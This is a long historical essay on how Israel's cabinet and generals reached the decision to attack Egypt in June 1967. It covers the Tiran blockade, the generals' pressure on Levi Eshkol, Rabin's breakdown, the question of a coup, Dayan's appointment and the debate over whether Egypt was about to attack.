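Oren thinks better of Eshkol. As defence minister, Eshkol expanded the air and armoured forces, and he doubled the armoured corps' ammunition stocks when he learned they would last only three days of fighting. Both men may be right. Eshkol understood budgets and equipment, but many Israelis doubted that he could lead them in a war, and his officers must have noticed.

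### The straits and the case for speed

At dawn on 23 May, Lior woke Eshkol with the news that Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran, the route for most of Israel's oil. According to Oren, the generals all recommended an immediate military response. Aharon Yariv, the head of military intelligence, warned that Israel would otherwise lose its credibility and that the Arab states would see its weakness as an opportunity. Ezer Weizman, the head of operations, said, "We must strike the enemy now and swiftly," because other Arab forces would join Egypt if Israel waited. Both men argued that Israel's position would get worse, and neither argument depended on an imminent Egyptian attack. Their motive was therefore more preventive than preemptive.

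Over the next few days, the officers added more specific military reasons for hurrying. They feared losing surprise, but Weizman admitted to the ministers on 23 May that the chance of strategic surprise had gone, since Egypt now expected a war. He said the air force was still confident of tactical surprise, meaning that it could strike at a moment Egypt did not expect. This weakened the case for attacking at once, because the surprise that remained might survive a delay.

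But it would not survive an Egyptian attack on Israel's airfields, and Eshkol understood that as well as his generals did. On 21 May he had told the cabinet that "the first five minutes will be decisive" and that the question was who would hit the other side's airfields first.

The officers also warned that Egypt would dig in. Yariv told the parliamentary committee that since 19 May Egyptian units had been spreading out, digging positions and covering an exposed flank. He added that this had greatly reduced their capacity to attack. The digging therefore made an Israeli offensive harder and, for a time, an Egyptian one less likely.

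Their third warning, on 24 May, was about casualties. The general staff predicted that ten thousand Israeli soldiers would die in the coming war, and declared that "every delay is a gamble with Israel's survival". The number was terrifying in a country of fewer than three million people, but it was an estimate for the whole war, and ministers could not tell from it how many more soldiers would die if they waited another week.

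Two ministers, Yigal Allon and Yisrael Galili, sided with the army on 23 May. Interior Minister Moshe Haim Shapira and Education Minister Zalman Aran opposed any use of force. Eshkol said he would not strike first while the government was divided and diplomacy still had a chance. The ministers granted Johnson's request for 48 hours and sent Foreign Minister Abba Eban abroad to find out what the Western powers would do.

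Rabin's position that day is not entirely clear. Oren describes the generals as united in favor of immediate action, but Tablet's account of the transcripts includes Rabin among those who accepted that Israel must first convince the Americans it was not rushing to war. He may have recommended an attack as a soldier and accepted a delay as the cabinet's adviser, but by that night he was unable to serve in either role.

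### Rabin's collapse

Rabin broke down on the night of 23 May, after a bad meeting with Ben-Gurion. When Ben-Gurion resigned in 1963, Rabin had told him it was a "disaster" and that the army would struggle without him. Rabin may well have hoped for his encouragement now, but Ben-Gurion opposed the war that Rabin's generals wanted. Steve Rodan writes in a blog post that Ben-Gurion wanted Israel to do nothing without American permission, and warned Rabin that he would be responsible for the coming debacle. Rodan thinks Ben-Gurion also hoped to replace Eshkol. But Ben-Gurion had good reason for caution, because the United States and the Soviet Union had made him give up everything the army had captured in the 1956 war.

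The man Rabin most admired was therefore telling him that he had brought Israel too close to war, while his own officers complained that it was not fighting soon enough. He had to represent the army and the cabinet to each other. Eshkol, his minister, had never commanded troops, so Rabin could not easily leave the military judgment to him.

Rabin's wife, Leah, called a doctor. We Are The Mighty's *This leader had a complete nervous breakdown during the Six-Day War* names him as Eliyahu Gilon, the army's chief physician, who diagnosed acute anxiety and gave Rabin a tranquillizer. The army hid the collapse from the public, and the eventual explanation was "nicotine poisoning". Weizman came to the house that night and found Rabin silent and deeply depressed. By this account, Rabin said he had endangered the state through his mistakes and that Israel faced "the biggest and most brutal war yet".

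In a report he filed six months later, Weizman claimed that Rabin had offered to hand over his post. Weizman said he had declined, partly for the sake of national morale and partly to help guide the government towards a decision to fight. Rabin denied that the conversation took place.

Weizman had personal reasons for telling the story. According to JTA's *Rabin admits he had a breakdown as parties agree to stop heckling*, he revealed the collapse publicly in 1974, when he was trying to persuade the Labor Party to choose Shimon Peres over Rabin as its leader. His original report is more credible because it predates that quarrel, but he wrote it as Rabin's term was ending, when Weizman was an obvious candidate to succeed him. The breakdown is beyond doubt, but the evidence for the offer of the post is Weizman's own account.

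Rabin gave his own explanation during the 1992 election campaign, when the rival Likud party was portraying him as a drinker who could not make decisions under pressure. He told the newspaper *Hadashot* that he had been under intense military and political strain in May 1967, and that he alone had been responsible for keeping the army ready for battle. His wife insisted that he rest, a medical officer gave him a sedative, and he slept for 24 hours. This is the mildest version, and he gave it in his own defence. *The Jerusalem Post* says he was away for 36 hours.

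Weizman stood in for Rabin and lobbied Eshkol for a preemptive strike. Eshkol refused, as he had the day before, when Rabin was still on duty. The government had already promised the Americans that it would wait 48 hours, and Eban had not yet reached Washington. No decision in the published record depended on Rabin's absence, though the change of command might have mattered a great deal if Egypt had attacked on 24 May.

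The episode's effect on Rabin himself is less clear. The Jerusalem Post describes him as returning clearly convinced that there was no alternative to war. Oren writes that Rabin supported Eshkol's diplomacy on his return because he wanted history to record that "before acting, we did everything we could to find a diplomatic solution". Those words suggest that he expected to fight but wanted Israel to be able to say it had tried to avoid war.

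### 25 and 26 May: "Pearl Harbored"

On his return, Rabin proposed testing the Americans by telling them that Israel expected an Egyptian attack and asking them to declare that an attack on Israel was an attack on the United States. He said such a declaration "could be our only reason to wait". Eshkol sent the request to Eban on 25 May.

The next day, Yaakov Herzog, the director-general of Eshkol's office, gave the parliamentary committee another reason for the request. If Israel later had to act alone, the Americans could not complain that it had "Pearl Harbored" them, as Japan had by attacking the American fleet during negotiations in 1941. As Herzog expected, the answer was unsatisfactory, since Johnson replied that he could not commit American forces without Congress.

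Documents from the time indicate that on 25 May the senior officers and Allon persuaded Eshkol that an Egyptian attack might come at any moment and that the army had to strike first. He considered calling an urgent government meeting to decide on war. Eban's mission stopped him, because Israel could hardly start a war while its foreign minister was on his way to discuss peace with the American president. These documents conflict with Rabin's later account, in which Eshkol firmly rejected the army's pressure that day.

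The ministers met around noon on 26 May, and the Wilson Center's *Minutes of an Extended Meeting of the Ministerial Committee on Security Issues* (1967) contains some of the discussion. Shapira's National Religious Party wanted to bring opposition parties into the government, which Eshkol took as a criticism. He asked the party's representative what the government had done wrong, and whether its offence was not going to war.

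Rabin and Weizman then came in to report that Egyptian MiG fighters had flown over southern Israel. The MiGs had flown above 50,000 feet, out of reach of Israel's Hawk missiles, and Israeli fighters had chased them halfway across Sinai without catching them. Rabin said it was the second such flight, after one on 17 May. The aircraft had headed for the nuclear reactor at Dimona, Israel's most sensitive site. Oren describes Eshkol losing his temper with Shapira because they were "arguing over Ben-Gurion" while Egypt had aircraft above the reactor. Oren dates this to 24 May, but the minutes suggest it happened on the 26th.

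Rabin asked to speak to Eshkol alone. The Wilson Center's *Document Notes* cite the historians Shimon Golan and Ami Gluska for what followed. Rabin told Eshkol of a worrying intercepted message about coordination between Egyptian fighters and bombers. Weizman went further and said that at least forty aircraft might attack Dimona, perhaps that night. Eshkol went back to his ministers and apparently kept this to himself, although it might have panicked the cabinet into war. He said only that both officers were concerned, "each with his own temperament", Weizman's being the more excitable.

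At four o'clock Eshkol, Rabin and Yariv briefed the cross-party parliamentary committee. Rabin said little. He told the members that Israel could withstand an Egyptian attack, and that an Israeli attack would not break the Egyptian army but could take some territory. When Menachem Begin, the leader of the opposition, complained that this explained almost nothing, Rabin would not elaborate. Another member asked why the army had not called up everyone it needed to defend the other fronts, and Rabin replied, "I believe we still have time." He had been equally careful with the ministers that day. Jewish Journal's *Six comments new documents six day war* quotes a transcript of their meeting, in which he hedged his answer about Israel's prospects and made it conditional on tactical surprise.

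Eshkol described the pressure on him more openly than Rabin did. He said some commanders were telling him that "each half a day passing, every hour passing might be crucial". He described the choice as "To do - is harsh; not to do - maybe even harsher." He suspected that doing nothing was dangerous, but he would not act while Eban was in Washington, because it would look as if Israel had sent him there to lull the Americans. He also insisted that one man could not make such a decision.

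The official record stops at 6.45 p.m., when a religious member objected to note-taking on the Sabbath. The chairman, David Hacohen, was annoyed and later wrote down his own remarks for the file. He thought that Eshkol had been right to wait for Eban but that any further delay would endanger Israel's existence. He added that he too was meeting the commanders, and that nobody could disregard their warning that Israel could lose no more time. The officers were evidently making their case to politicians outside the government as well as to Eshkol.

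### 27 May: the cabinet divides

On 27 May the American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, went to Israel's defence ministry to pass on news of Eban's talks. His report, the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State* (1967), is the best outside evidence of what the generals were doing. He wrote that the Israeli military was "pressing very hard" for permission to strike first, and was probably warning Eshkol of "dire military consequences" if he refused. Barbour had not heard the officers give Eshkol this warning, but it was a sensible inference.

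According to the telegram, Levavi, the director-general of Israel's foreign ministry, also suggested that Washington secretly send an American officer to discuss its intelligence directly with the Israeli military, which might calm the generals. He could not contradict them about Egyptian aircraft himself, and he seems to have thought they would listen only to another soldier.

The whole cabinet met that evening. Rabin opened by saying, "The noose is closing around our necks." Eban came from the airport after ten o'clock and reported that Johnson was firmly committed to reopening the straits and firmly opposed to an Israeli first strike. Johnson was planning an international convoy to break the blockade. He had told Eban, "Israel will not be alone unless it decides to go it alone."

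Allon asked whether anyone wanted to let the enemy strike first just to prove who had started the war. Galili thought that Nasser was exposing Israel's unwillingness to fight. The transport minister, Moshe Carmel, said that only destroying Egypt's power could save Israel.

Shapira answered most bluntly, saying that he had more confidence in the American promises than in the army's ability to break the Egyptians. Unlike most of the ministers who wanted to wait, he was disputing the generals' military judgment. He had no military expertise, but only the day before, Rabin had told the parliamentary committee that an Israeli attack would not break the Egyptian army. Shapira had also called for Ben-Gurion's return to power and was threatening to resign unless Eshkol brought in the opposition parties. These demands were consistent with his dislike of war, since Ben-Gurion opposed a war too. Shapira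 presumably wanted a leader whom the public would trust if he chose to wait.

Other ministers had different fears. Aran had warned earlier that the Soviet Union would destroy Tel Aviv if Israel fired first, and he now saw advantages in trusting Johnson. Moshe Kol, the tourism minister, thought it dangerous to alienate the Americans. Pinhas Sapir, the finance minister, doubted that Israel could bear casualties on the scale the Arab states could, and said that it was hard to create a state but easy to lose one.

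Oren reports that Eshkol weighed these arguments and said he favoured a preemptive strike. But it was four in the morning, and he wanted his ministers to decide with clear heads, so he sent them home.

Two telegrams arrived from Washington soon afterwards. Johnson repeated his promise about the convoy, warned that the Soviet Union might intervene, and said that Israel must not make itself responsible for starting a war. Oren writes that when the ministers met again on Sunday afternoon, they were split nine to nine, although Eshkol had expected a majority for war. If he is right, Johnson's messages influenced more ministers in a few hours than the general staff had in five days of pressure.

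According to Oren, Eshkol could have broken the tie with an extra vote but chose not to. Eban and Shapira were threatening to resign if the government voted for war, and Eshkol did not think a country should go to war on a one-vote majority. The government announced that closing the straits was an act of aggression and that Israel would defend itself "at the appropriate time".

### 28 May: the radio and the general staff

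Eshkol went straight to the studios of Israel Radio to explain the decision to the country. He was a poor speaker and had admitted in 1963 that he feared public speaking. The script was crumpled and full of handwritten corrections. He stumbled over it live, and to listeners he did not seem to know what he wanted to say. The Israel State Archives catalogue still lists the broadcast as "the stammering speech". Some soldiers in the Negev desert were said to have wept as they listened.

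He then drove to army headquarters. The Jerusalem Post reports that Rabin had arranged the meeting so that the generals could convince Eshkol of the urgency and show him their confidence. The government had decided against them before the meeting began.

Eshkol told the generals that starting a war made no political or diplomatic sense, and perhaps no moral sense. He said the army would have to hold back for "a week or two or even longer" while the Americans organized their convoy. He said he knew they were unhappy, but that maturity required them to accept the test.

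The officers attacked the decision for more than an hour. Oren quotes several of them:

- **Yeshayahu Gavish**, who commanded the southern front, said that the straits would still be closed in two weeks and Israel would be worse off. "More of our men will die."
- **Uzi Narkiss**, of Central Command, worried about the younger generation, "who will never understand why the IDF did not attack".
- **Avraham Yoffe**, a divisional commander, accused the government of stopping the army from carrying out "a mission that the people want".
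- **Aharon Yariv** said that "Israel cannot expect anybody else to do its dirty work".
- **Ariel Sharon**, another divisional commander, was the fiercest. He said that Israelis were ready to fight and pay the price, and that the issue was no longer the straits but the nation's existence.

Some accounts of the generals' revolt quote Matti Peled, the army's quartermaster, demanding to know what the government was waiting for. Tablet's transcripts place this demand at a later meeting, on 2 June.

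Only Gavish's warning about casualties depended on his military knowledge, and he seems to have given no number. Narkiss spoke about morale in years to come, Yoffe about public opinion, and Yariv about whether to trust the Americans. The ministers had at least as much right to judge those questions as the generals did. The officers used their standing as soldiers to support largely political arguments, much as Moltke had in his 1914 memorandum to Bethmann.

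Eshkol told the generals that Israel had not created its army to fight wars of choice, and that the presence of Egyptian troops in Sinai did not by itself justify an attack. He defended waiting as a form of strength, saying that "deterrence means having patience." Israel would also need a friendly government in Washington to replace the weapons it lost in a war, he argued, and the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had warned that acting alone would be "catastrophic". The Jerusalem Post adds that the generals' tone offended him, and that he told them the military would not direct affairs of state.

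Israel's Ministry of Defense records that some of the generals mocked the government's "impotence", but claims that Eshkol then convinced everyone present. This is hard to believe, because The Jerusalem Post describes an angry ending and generals who were furious with the decision. They did obey Eshkol, which was all he needed that night.

*Chief of Staff, Yitzhak Rabin's Testimony*, extracts published by Israel's Defense Ministry archive, helps explain the army's frustration. In September 1967, Rabin said he thought another two weeks of waiting would have broken Israel, because the Arab states could keep their armies in the field for much longer. So when Eshkol asked his officers for at least a week or two, they heard him proposing to use up nearly all the time Israel had. The generals sincerely believed in the danger but overestimated it. Rabin admitted that he had credited the Egyptians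 with more ability than they showed in the war.

### Did officers consider a coup?

Some Israeli historians have called the 28 May meeting a "putsch" against Eshkol. Oren rejects this, saying there is no evidence for it. He thinks the meeting shows Israeli democracy working, because the officers spoke their minds to a civilian who then overruled them.

According to the Jerusalem Post, Ben-Gurion feared an attempted coup at the time and told an old associate, "That would be the final disaster." His worry deserves some attention because he still had many friends in the army. But he had been trying for years to prove that Eshkol could not govern, and he gave no names and described no plan. Barbour's telegram is more useful because he was trying to tell his own government exactly how much pressure Eshkol was under. He described a threat of military disaster for Israel if Eshkol did not strike,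 but did not suggest that the army might disobey. In the remarks Oren quotes from 28 May, no officer threatens to disobey either.

The stronger evidence is testimony by Sharon that Gluska found in the army's archives. Sharon recalled telling fellow officers that if the cabinet would not act, the generals could inform the ministers that their decisions were endangering the state, ask them to "step into the next room and wait there", and then start the war. He believed the ministers would have accepted this with relief.

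Oren published his article before Gluska's book, so his claim that there was no evidence needs some correction, because at least one general had talked about taking the decision away from the government. *Book sheds light on ’67 war*, a November 2004 report by the news agency JTA, described this as a proposal to attack without the government's approval. Gluska treated it as "nothing more than thinking out loud". He acknowledged that other commanders may have had the same thought, but The Jerusalem Post found no sign that any of them shared it.

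Sharon's account is also less reliable because he was describing his own boldness. Nobody could check whether his colleagues would have followed him or whether the ministers would have given up power without resistance. But he had little to gain by inventing a remark that made him look disloyal, so he probably said something of the kind. No one has shown that officers took any practical step, such as sounding out units or agreeing on a signal.

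Rabin himself suggested one of the diplomatic approaches to Washington, and when the cabinet decided to wait, the army waited. The events up to 28 May therefore do not support the argument in *عملية صنع قرار حرب حزيران/ يونيو 1967 في إسرائيل* ("Israel's decision-making for the June 1967 war"), an Arabic study published for the war's fiftieth anniversary, that the military coerced the government into war by various means and refused any peaceful solution. If the generals did coerce the government, they did it in the following week.

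## What changed between 29 May and the attack of 5 June?

On 28 May 1967 Israel's cabinet was evenly split over attacking Egypt, and by 4 June only two ministers were still opposed. During that week Levi Eshkol gave up the defence ministry to Moshe Dayan, Jordan put its army under Egyptian command, and the American plan to reopen the straits failed. The generals kept up their pressure, but they used much the same arguments that had failed to persuade the cabinet on 28 May.

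### How Eshkol lost the defence ministry

The morning after Eshkol stumbled through his radio speech, the newspaper *Ha'aretz* declared his government, as it then stood, unfit to lead the country through the crisis. Even Citizens for Eshkol, a group formed during the 1965 election, wanted a national unity government that included Dayan and Ben-Gurion. Oren describes a cartoon in the daily *Ma'ariv* of Nasser driving a tank over Eshkol in his bed.

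Dayan had commanded the army in the 1956 war and now belonged to Rafi, the party Ben-Gurion had founded after turning against Eshkol. According to the Center for Israel Education's *Levi Eshkol Appoints Moshe Dayan as Defense Minister*, Rafi, Gahal (Menachem Begin's right-wing bloc) and the National Religious Party proposed him for defence minister on 29 May. Eshkol could not easily ignore the National Religious Party, because it was part of his own coalition.

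Begin had first asked for Ben-Gurion. *In the Shadow of War*, an article in the religious newspaper Yated Ne'eman, quotes cabinet records in which Eshkol lists the arrangements Begin had offered him, including one that would have made Ben-Gurion prime minister and Eshkol his deputy. Eshkol said that these two horses would never pull the same cart. He would leave the government if that would save the country, but he would not sit in one with Ben-Gurion. The housing minister, Mordechai Bentov, did not want Ben-Gurion as defence minister either, and Yosef Sapir of Gahal thought him too old to make the decisions.

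Eshkol tried to give the ministry to Yigal Allon, the labour minister, probably to keep it out of Rafi's hands. He is unlikely to have chosen Allon to avoid a war, because Allon had wanted to attack since 23 May. JTA's *Israel Cabinet Approves Eshkol Plan for a National Unity Government* reported that the cabinet agreed to Allon after a stormy debate, on condition that Dayan received another major post. But many branches of Mapai, Eshkol's own party, insisted on Dayan, and two coalition parties threatened to leave unless the opposition joined the government.

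Mapai's secretary, Golda Meir, suggested making Dayan deputy prime minister or commander of the southern front. According to JTA, Dayan told Eshkol that he would prefer an army post under Rabin, but Oren writes that he would accept nothing less than the defence ministry. Allon finally withdrew his candidacy, and on 1 June Eshkol gave in and appointed Dayan defence minister.

The cabinet approved the change unanimously, and the new coalition held 111 of the 120 seats in parliament. Eshkol made Dayan promise not to authorise operations beyond the war plan the cabinet had approved, and not to bomb Arab cities unless the Arabs bombed Israeli ones first. He also appointed Yigael Yadin, a former chief of staff, as his own defence adviser.

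The interior minister, Moshe Haim Shapira, had helped to force Dayan on Eshkol while still opposing an early war. "You want Dayan and you don't want war?" Eshkol asked him. Shapira's party colleague Zerach Warhaftig, the minister of religious affairs, had told the cabinet that they preferred Ben-Gurion as defence minister and wanted Dayan only if Ben-Gurion refused. Ben-Gurion shared their wish to wait, but Dayan wanted to attack at once. Shapira may have cared more about unity by then, since he begged his colleagues to stop squabbling over who would be above whom.

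### Did officers lobby for Dayan?

Officers had the opportunity to press for Dayan's appointment. IDF Archives' *The National Unity Government* records that Dayan asked Eshkol on 25 May to call him up for service, and that he toured army units inspecting their plans. But the clearest sign of a senior officer's view of the appointment came from Ezer Weizman, the head of operations, who wanted Eshkol, the existing minister, to give the order himself. During the dispute, Weizman stormed into Eshkol's office, threw his general's insignia on the desk and shouted, "Why waste your time with Moshe Dayan? Give the order and we will win!"

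Muhareb argues in *The Israeli Decision to Go to War in June 1967* that generals shaped public opinion through their contacts with editors and leading journalists. If so, the army's impatience probably did Eshkol some harm in the press, but this does not show that any general asked an editor or a party leader to back Dayan. The public had its own reasons for wanting Dayan, and soldiers' wives and mothers were already demonstrating for him outside Eshkol's office on 27 May, the day before the generals confronted Eshkol. Pressure from the parties and the public brought Dayan into the government, and the officers' known lack of confidence in Eshkol made that pressure harder for him to resist.

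### 2 June: the ministers meet the general staff

The new government met the general staff at army headquarters on the morning of Friday 2 June. Ginsburg's *Revealed, the war before the Six Day War* and Oren both date the meeting to 3 June. But Ynet's *Documents from IDF archive shed new light on Six-Day War*, which covers the same release of documents as Ginsburg, and the army's own archive both give 2 June. The cabinet transcripts confirm the earlier date, because they show Eshkol telling his ministers at half past midnight on 2 June that they would meet the generals later that morning.

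The date of the meeting affects how patient Eshkol appears. He had sent Meir Amit, head of the Mossad intelligence agency, to Washington to find out how the Americans would react to an Israeli attack. As Sofer explains, Eshkol was still waiting for Amit's report when he asked for more time. Oren places Amit's return before the meeting, which makes Eshkol seem to be asking for more time even after hearing the report.

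Aharon Yariv, the head of military intelligence, spoke first. He expected nothing to improve Israel's position over the next two or three weeks, while Egypt would keep fortifying, training and receiving Soviet weapons. Each day, he said, "significantly reduces Israel's chances of achieving aerial supremacy". He also predicted, based on foreign press reports and "all kinds of hints", that Johnson would be angry and other countries would condemn Israel, but that the United States would probably not obstruct a quick victory.

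Rabin was gloomier. He said he did not want war for its own sake and would not mind if someone else solved the problem, but he did not believe anyone would. He warned of heavy casualties and a serious danger to Israel's existence.

Mordechai Hod, the air force commander responsible for the opening attack, argued that Israel was too small to defend itself against bombers over its own territory. It had to destroy them or deter Arab governments from using them, and he worried that those governments were losing their fear of his air force. He said he was ready to attack without waiting even 24 hours. But in Tablet's account of the transcripts, he also said that the air force would do its job under any conditions, though each day of delay could increase the losses. He therefore expected the attack to succeed even if it came later.

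Ariel Sharon promised to destroy the Egyptian army completely. He said that "hesitation and foot dragging" had deprived Israel of its main deterrent, the Arab states' fear of Israel, and that the operation would now cause more casualties. He wanted a victory that would leave the Egyptians unwilling to fight for a generation or two, which is a preventive aim. He also scorned the government for asking one great power after another to save Israel.

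The quartermaster, Matti Peled, told the ministers that Egypt's army needed another year and a half to prepare for war, and that Nasser had sent it forward unready because he was counting on Israel to hesitate. Peled accused the government of lacking faith in its soldiers, warned that the economy was weakening, and demanded to know what everyone was waiting for.

Peled's son writes in *Six days in Israel, 45 years ago* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) that the generals never mentioned a threat that day, only an opportunity. This fits his father's argument well, but not Rabin's or that of Yariv, who warned that Egypt might strike the Dimona reactor or Israel's airfields. The generals all wanted to attack soon, but they had not agreed on whether Egypt was ready for war and therefore dangerous, or unprepared and therefore vulnerable.

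Most of the ministers still had strong doubts. Shapira said, "I am ready to fight, but not to commit suicide." He asked what protection the cities had against bombing, at a time when workers were digging mass graves in a Tel Aviv park. Warhaftig did not want Israel to start the war. Others worried that an air attack on Egypt would leave the north exposed to Syria. Yisrael Barzilai, the health minister, asked whether the Soviet Union would intervene. Rabin found that hard to believe, and expected Moscow and Washington to stop the fighting quickly.

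Eshkol answered Sharon that all the army's material strength "comes from this running around". As on 28 May, he argued that Israel needed an ally to rearm it after a war, since it could not quickly learn to build its own aircraft engines and might have to fight every ten years. He reminded the officers that the Arabs would still be there after a military victory, and spoke of the wives and mothers who would lose husbands and sons.

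On 28 May Eshkol had asked the army to wait a week or two, but now he wanted only "a few more days". He had also asked Rabin whether waiting three or four weeks would be any worse than waiting two. The answer would have told him how much harm delay would do, but Rabin said that "in a week or two or three or four, the situation will be worse". In the extracts that Ynet and Ginsburg published, no officer says how much worse. When Peled demanded an explanation yet again, Eshkol replied, "If I haven't explained this until now - I will not explain further."

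### Choosing 5 June

Eshkol moved towards war soon after leaving the generals. According to IDF Archives' *Going to war*, Dayan proposed attacking on 5 June at a consultation in Eshkol's office. Foreign Minister Abba Eban admitted that Johnson could not keep his promises, and Eshkol accepted that diplomacy could go no further. According to The Jewish Press (2012), Eshkol, Dayan and Rabin set the date that Friday, subject to the cabinet's approval on Sunday. Eshkol still worried about the Americans, and asked Dayan how Israel could keep them from saying, "But you promised to wait".

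Amit's report eased that worry. He told Eshkol that the convoy would not sail and that, in his opinion, Washington would welcome any attack that succeeded in hurting Nasser. But Johnson's official position had not changed. As the cabinet gathered on 4 June, another message from him arrived, urging Israel not to start a war. The Soviet premier had also threatened that Israel would suffer the full consequences if it did, and France had announced a halt to arms shipments.

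According to Sofer, the ministers argued for seven hours that Sunday. Yariv reported that Iraqi troops were moving into Jordan and that some Egyptian commandos seemed to be preparing to attack. Eban said that the American effort to break the blockade needed at least another week and would do nothing about the Arab armies. The agriculture minister, Haim Gvati, teased his colleagues for imagining that the great powers would ever tell them it was time to attack. Shapira quoted Ben-Gurion's rule that Israel must never go to war without a great-power ally. "Then let Ben-Gurion go and find us an ally," Dayan answered. "I'm not sure we'll still be alive." By the end, Shapira had accepted that time had run out.

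The sources differ on the vote. Oren reports twelve ministers in favour and two against, while IDF Archives gives a majority of 18. The larger figure fits better. Eighteen ministers had split evenly a week earlier and three more had joined since, so a vote of twelve to two would leave about seven unaccounted for. The two figures may come from different meetings, because the smaller defence committee met that day before the full cabinet did.

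Only Barzilai and Bentov, of the left-wing Mapam party, held out. They still wanted to warn the great powers that Israel's patience was almost exhausted, but they later changed their votes.

The resolution called for a military strike to free Israel from encirclement and prevent an "impending assault". Jewish Virtual Library reproduces a much vaguer public version, which authorized Eshkol and Dayan to take the steps necessary to protect Israel. That evening, Rabin and the heads of the general staff decided to attack Egypt's airfields the next morning.

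### Why the ministers changed their minds

Dayan's arrival cannot explain most of the change. He, Begin and Yosef Sapir joined the cabinet, and their votes could have turned the nine-to-nine tie into a twelve-to-nine majority. But on 4 June only two ministers held out, so about seven of the nine earlier opponents must have changed their minds. Dayan made the decision faster by proposing a date and pressing for it. He may also have reassured ministers such as Shapira who had not trusted Eshkol to lead a war.

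The pact that Jordan signed with Egypt on 30 May probably changed more minds. Weizman had warned a week earlier that other Arab forces would join Egypt if Israel waited, and now ministers could see this happening without relying on the army's word. But most ministers were still reluctant on 2 June, so the pact was not enough by itself.

The failure of the convoy fits the timing better. Ministers such as Eban had argued for waiting because the Americans might reopen the straits. On 28 May Eban had threatened to resign if the government chose war, but a week later he told his colleagues that military action was necessary. Once he had given up on the convoy, the other ministers who had favoured waiting had little reason to continue. Hints that Washington would tolerate an attack also made it less risky.

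Peled's son writes that the cabinet "succumbed to the pressure of the army". Muhareb goes further and argues that the army coerced the government. His strongest evidence is that military intelligence alone prepared the official assessments, and no other body could check them. This gave the officers great influence over what ministers believed about Egyptian forces. But ministers learned of Jordan's pact and the convoy's failure from outside the army, and Amit's agency reported to Eshkol.

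The historian Guy Laron also blames generals in Egypt and Syria as well as Israel, and thinks economic trouble had left Eshkol too weak to restrain his own. Tikvah's *Fabricating the History of the Six-Day War* (2017) summarizes a hostile review by Uri Bar-Joseph and says Laron has little evidence. Eshkol was certainly weaker by June, but he had overruled the generals on 28 May and put them off again on the morning of 2 June.

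The officers' main success had come earlier, when they helped to persuade Eshkol. He favoured a strike by the night of 27 May, but before ordering one he wanted a united cabinet and some assurance about Washington, neither of which the generals could give him.

### What the delay gained and cost

Oren makes the best case for Eshkol's decision to wait. The United States had made Israel withdraw after the 1956 war, but in 1967 it helped Israel delay a United Nations ceasefire. Later that year it sponsored a resolution that, as Oren reads it, let Israel keep captured land until the Arab states committed to peace. Abe Fortas, a Supreme Court justice and friend of Johnson, told an Israeli diplomat on 1 June that it would have been hard to win the president's sympathy if Israel had not given the United States time to explore other options. It is uncertain how Johnson would have reacted to an attack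 on 28 May, but he had asked Israel that weekend not to attack.

The delay also helped the army. Rehavam Ze'evi, the deputy head of operations, later admitted that he and his fellow "war-horses" had never understood Eshkol, and that the delay had left the army fully trained. Oren adds that Arab commanders relaxed as the days passed. Yariv's fear about air supremacy proved wrong, since by 11.05 on the first morning the air force reported hitting at least 180 Egyptian aircraft.

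The officers were right about some of the disadvantages of waiting. Jordan allied with Egypt two days after Israel's cabinet decided to wait, and its army entered the war on 5 June. Israel might have avoided that second front by attacking on 28 May. Egypt also had another week to bring in troops and dig defences. In testimony reported in The Forward's *Archives Reveal Israel’s Secret 1967 Plan To ‘Drive Out All the Arabs’*, Rabin said that the economic strain of a longer wait might have forced Israel to attack anyway.

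The easy victory in the air also doesn't prove that waiting was safe. If Egypt had bombed Israel's airfields first, the same delay would have been a disaster. But Eshkol weighed that danger against the risk of fighting without American support, which the generals tended to treat as a minor problem. He probably judged the two risks better than they did, but he was also lucky that Egypt didn't strike first.

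Eshkol got little credit for it. In a survey of Israelis on the man of the year for 1967, 42 per cent chose Rabin, 27 per cent Dayan and 10 per cent Eshkol.

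## Did Israeli commanders believe Egypt was about to attack?

For a few days at the end of May 1967, several Israeli commanders believed Egypt might attack at any moment, but Israel did not strike then. By the time it attacked on 5 June, most of its generals were basing their case for a strike on what the country would lose by waiting. Much of that case would have held even if Egypt had never meant to start a war.

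Accounts of the crisis often fail to distinguish four beliefs an Israeli officer might have held: that Egypt would attack within days, that it would attack eventually, that Israel would lose if Egypt struck first, and that Arab governments were losing their fear of Israel. Only the expectation of an attack within days is a motive for preemption. Fear of a later war or of losing deterrence is a motive for preventive war. Fear of losing after an Egyptian first strike could support either policy, because it made even a small chance of attack hard to tolerate.

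### No war before 1970

In the mid-1960s Yariv's military intelligence directorate expected no war with the Arab states before 1970. Siman-Tov and Even (2018), in *The Six Day War*, trace its estimates through general staff records and officers' memoirs. The directorate thought that Egypt's army was not good enough, was busy fighting in Yemen, and would not attack without a united Arab front. In February 1967 Eshkol departed from his prepared speech and asked his senior officers whether they might be wrong. Gavish, the southern commander, also asked Yariv how he could be certain. Yariv conceded that the situation might deteriorate before 1970.

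The forecast took too little account of how Egypt would react if it thought Israel was about to attack Syria. Gavish remembered Yariv calling the 1966 defence pact between Egypt and Syria "just a piece of paper". In May 1967 the Soviet Union falsely told Syria, and apparently Egypt too, that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Yariv knew this was untrue, so the report did not worry him. Siman-Tov and Even think his directorate wrongly assumed that the other side could see what the directorate knew about Israel's own forces.

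Israel's leaders had also made the false report easier to believe by threatening Syria in public. The CIA memorandum *The Middle Eastern Crisis* (26 May 1967) judged that these threats had probably prompted Nasser's first moves, but doubted that they explained everything he did. Yariv thought Damascus and Cairo had taken the warnings of Rabin, the chief of staff, as a threat to the Syrian government, so Rabin had helped to provoke the deployment that his generals soon wanted to attack.

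The directorate at first thought Egypt had sent troops into Sinai for defence and deterrence. On 19 May Yariv told the general staff that he could not say whether Egypt had planned to escalate from the beginning, but that it was now ready to do so. Rabin replied that they were "finished with the issue of intentions" and would work from possibilities. This was sensible for an officer who had to prepare for the worst, but ministers could easily mistake a warning about what Egypt could do for a prediction of what it would do.

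After Egypt closed the straits, Yariv went further, telling the cabinet on 23 May that Nasser was now willing to fight a total war and even "to initiate one at a time he sees fit", according to Oren's *Did Israel Want the Six Day War?* On 28 May he admitted to the general staff that he had failed to foresee the crisis, and complained that Nasser was "changing his intentions like suits". He said Nasser was willing to attack and Israel must get ready, but he gave no date for an attack on either occasion.

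### The alarm over Dimona

The clearest warnings of an imminent attack came between 25 and 27 May. When Foreign Minister Eban landed in New York on the 25th, officials in Jerusalem told him by telegram that the Arabs were planning a total offensive and that Egypt would attack in two days. They instructed him to ask for an American guarantee, a request Rabin had suggested partly to test American intentions. Israel therefore had a reason to make the danger sound as urgent as possible.

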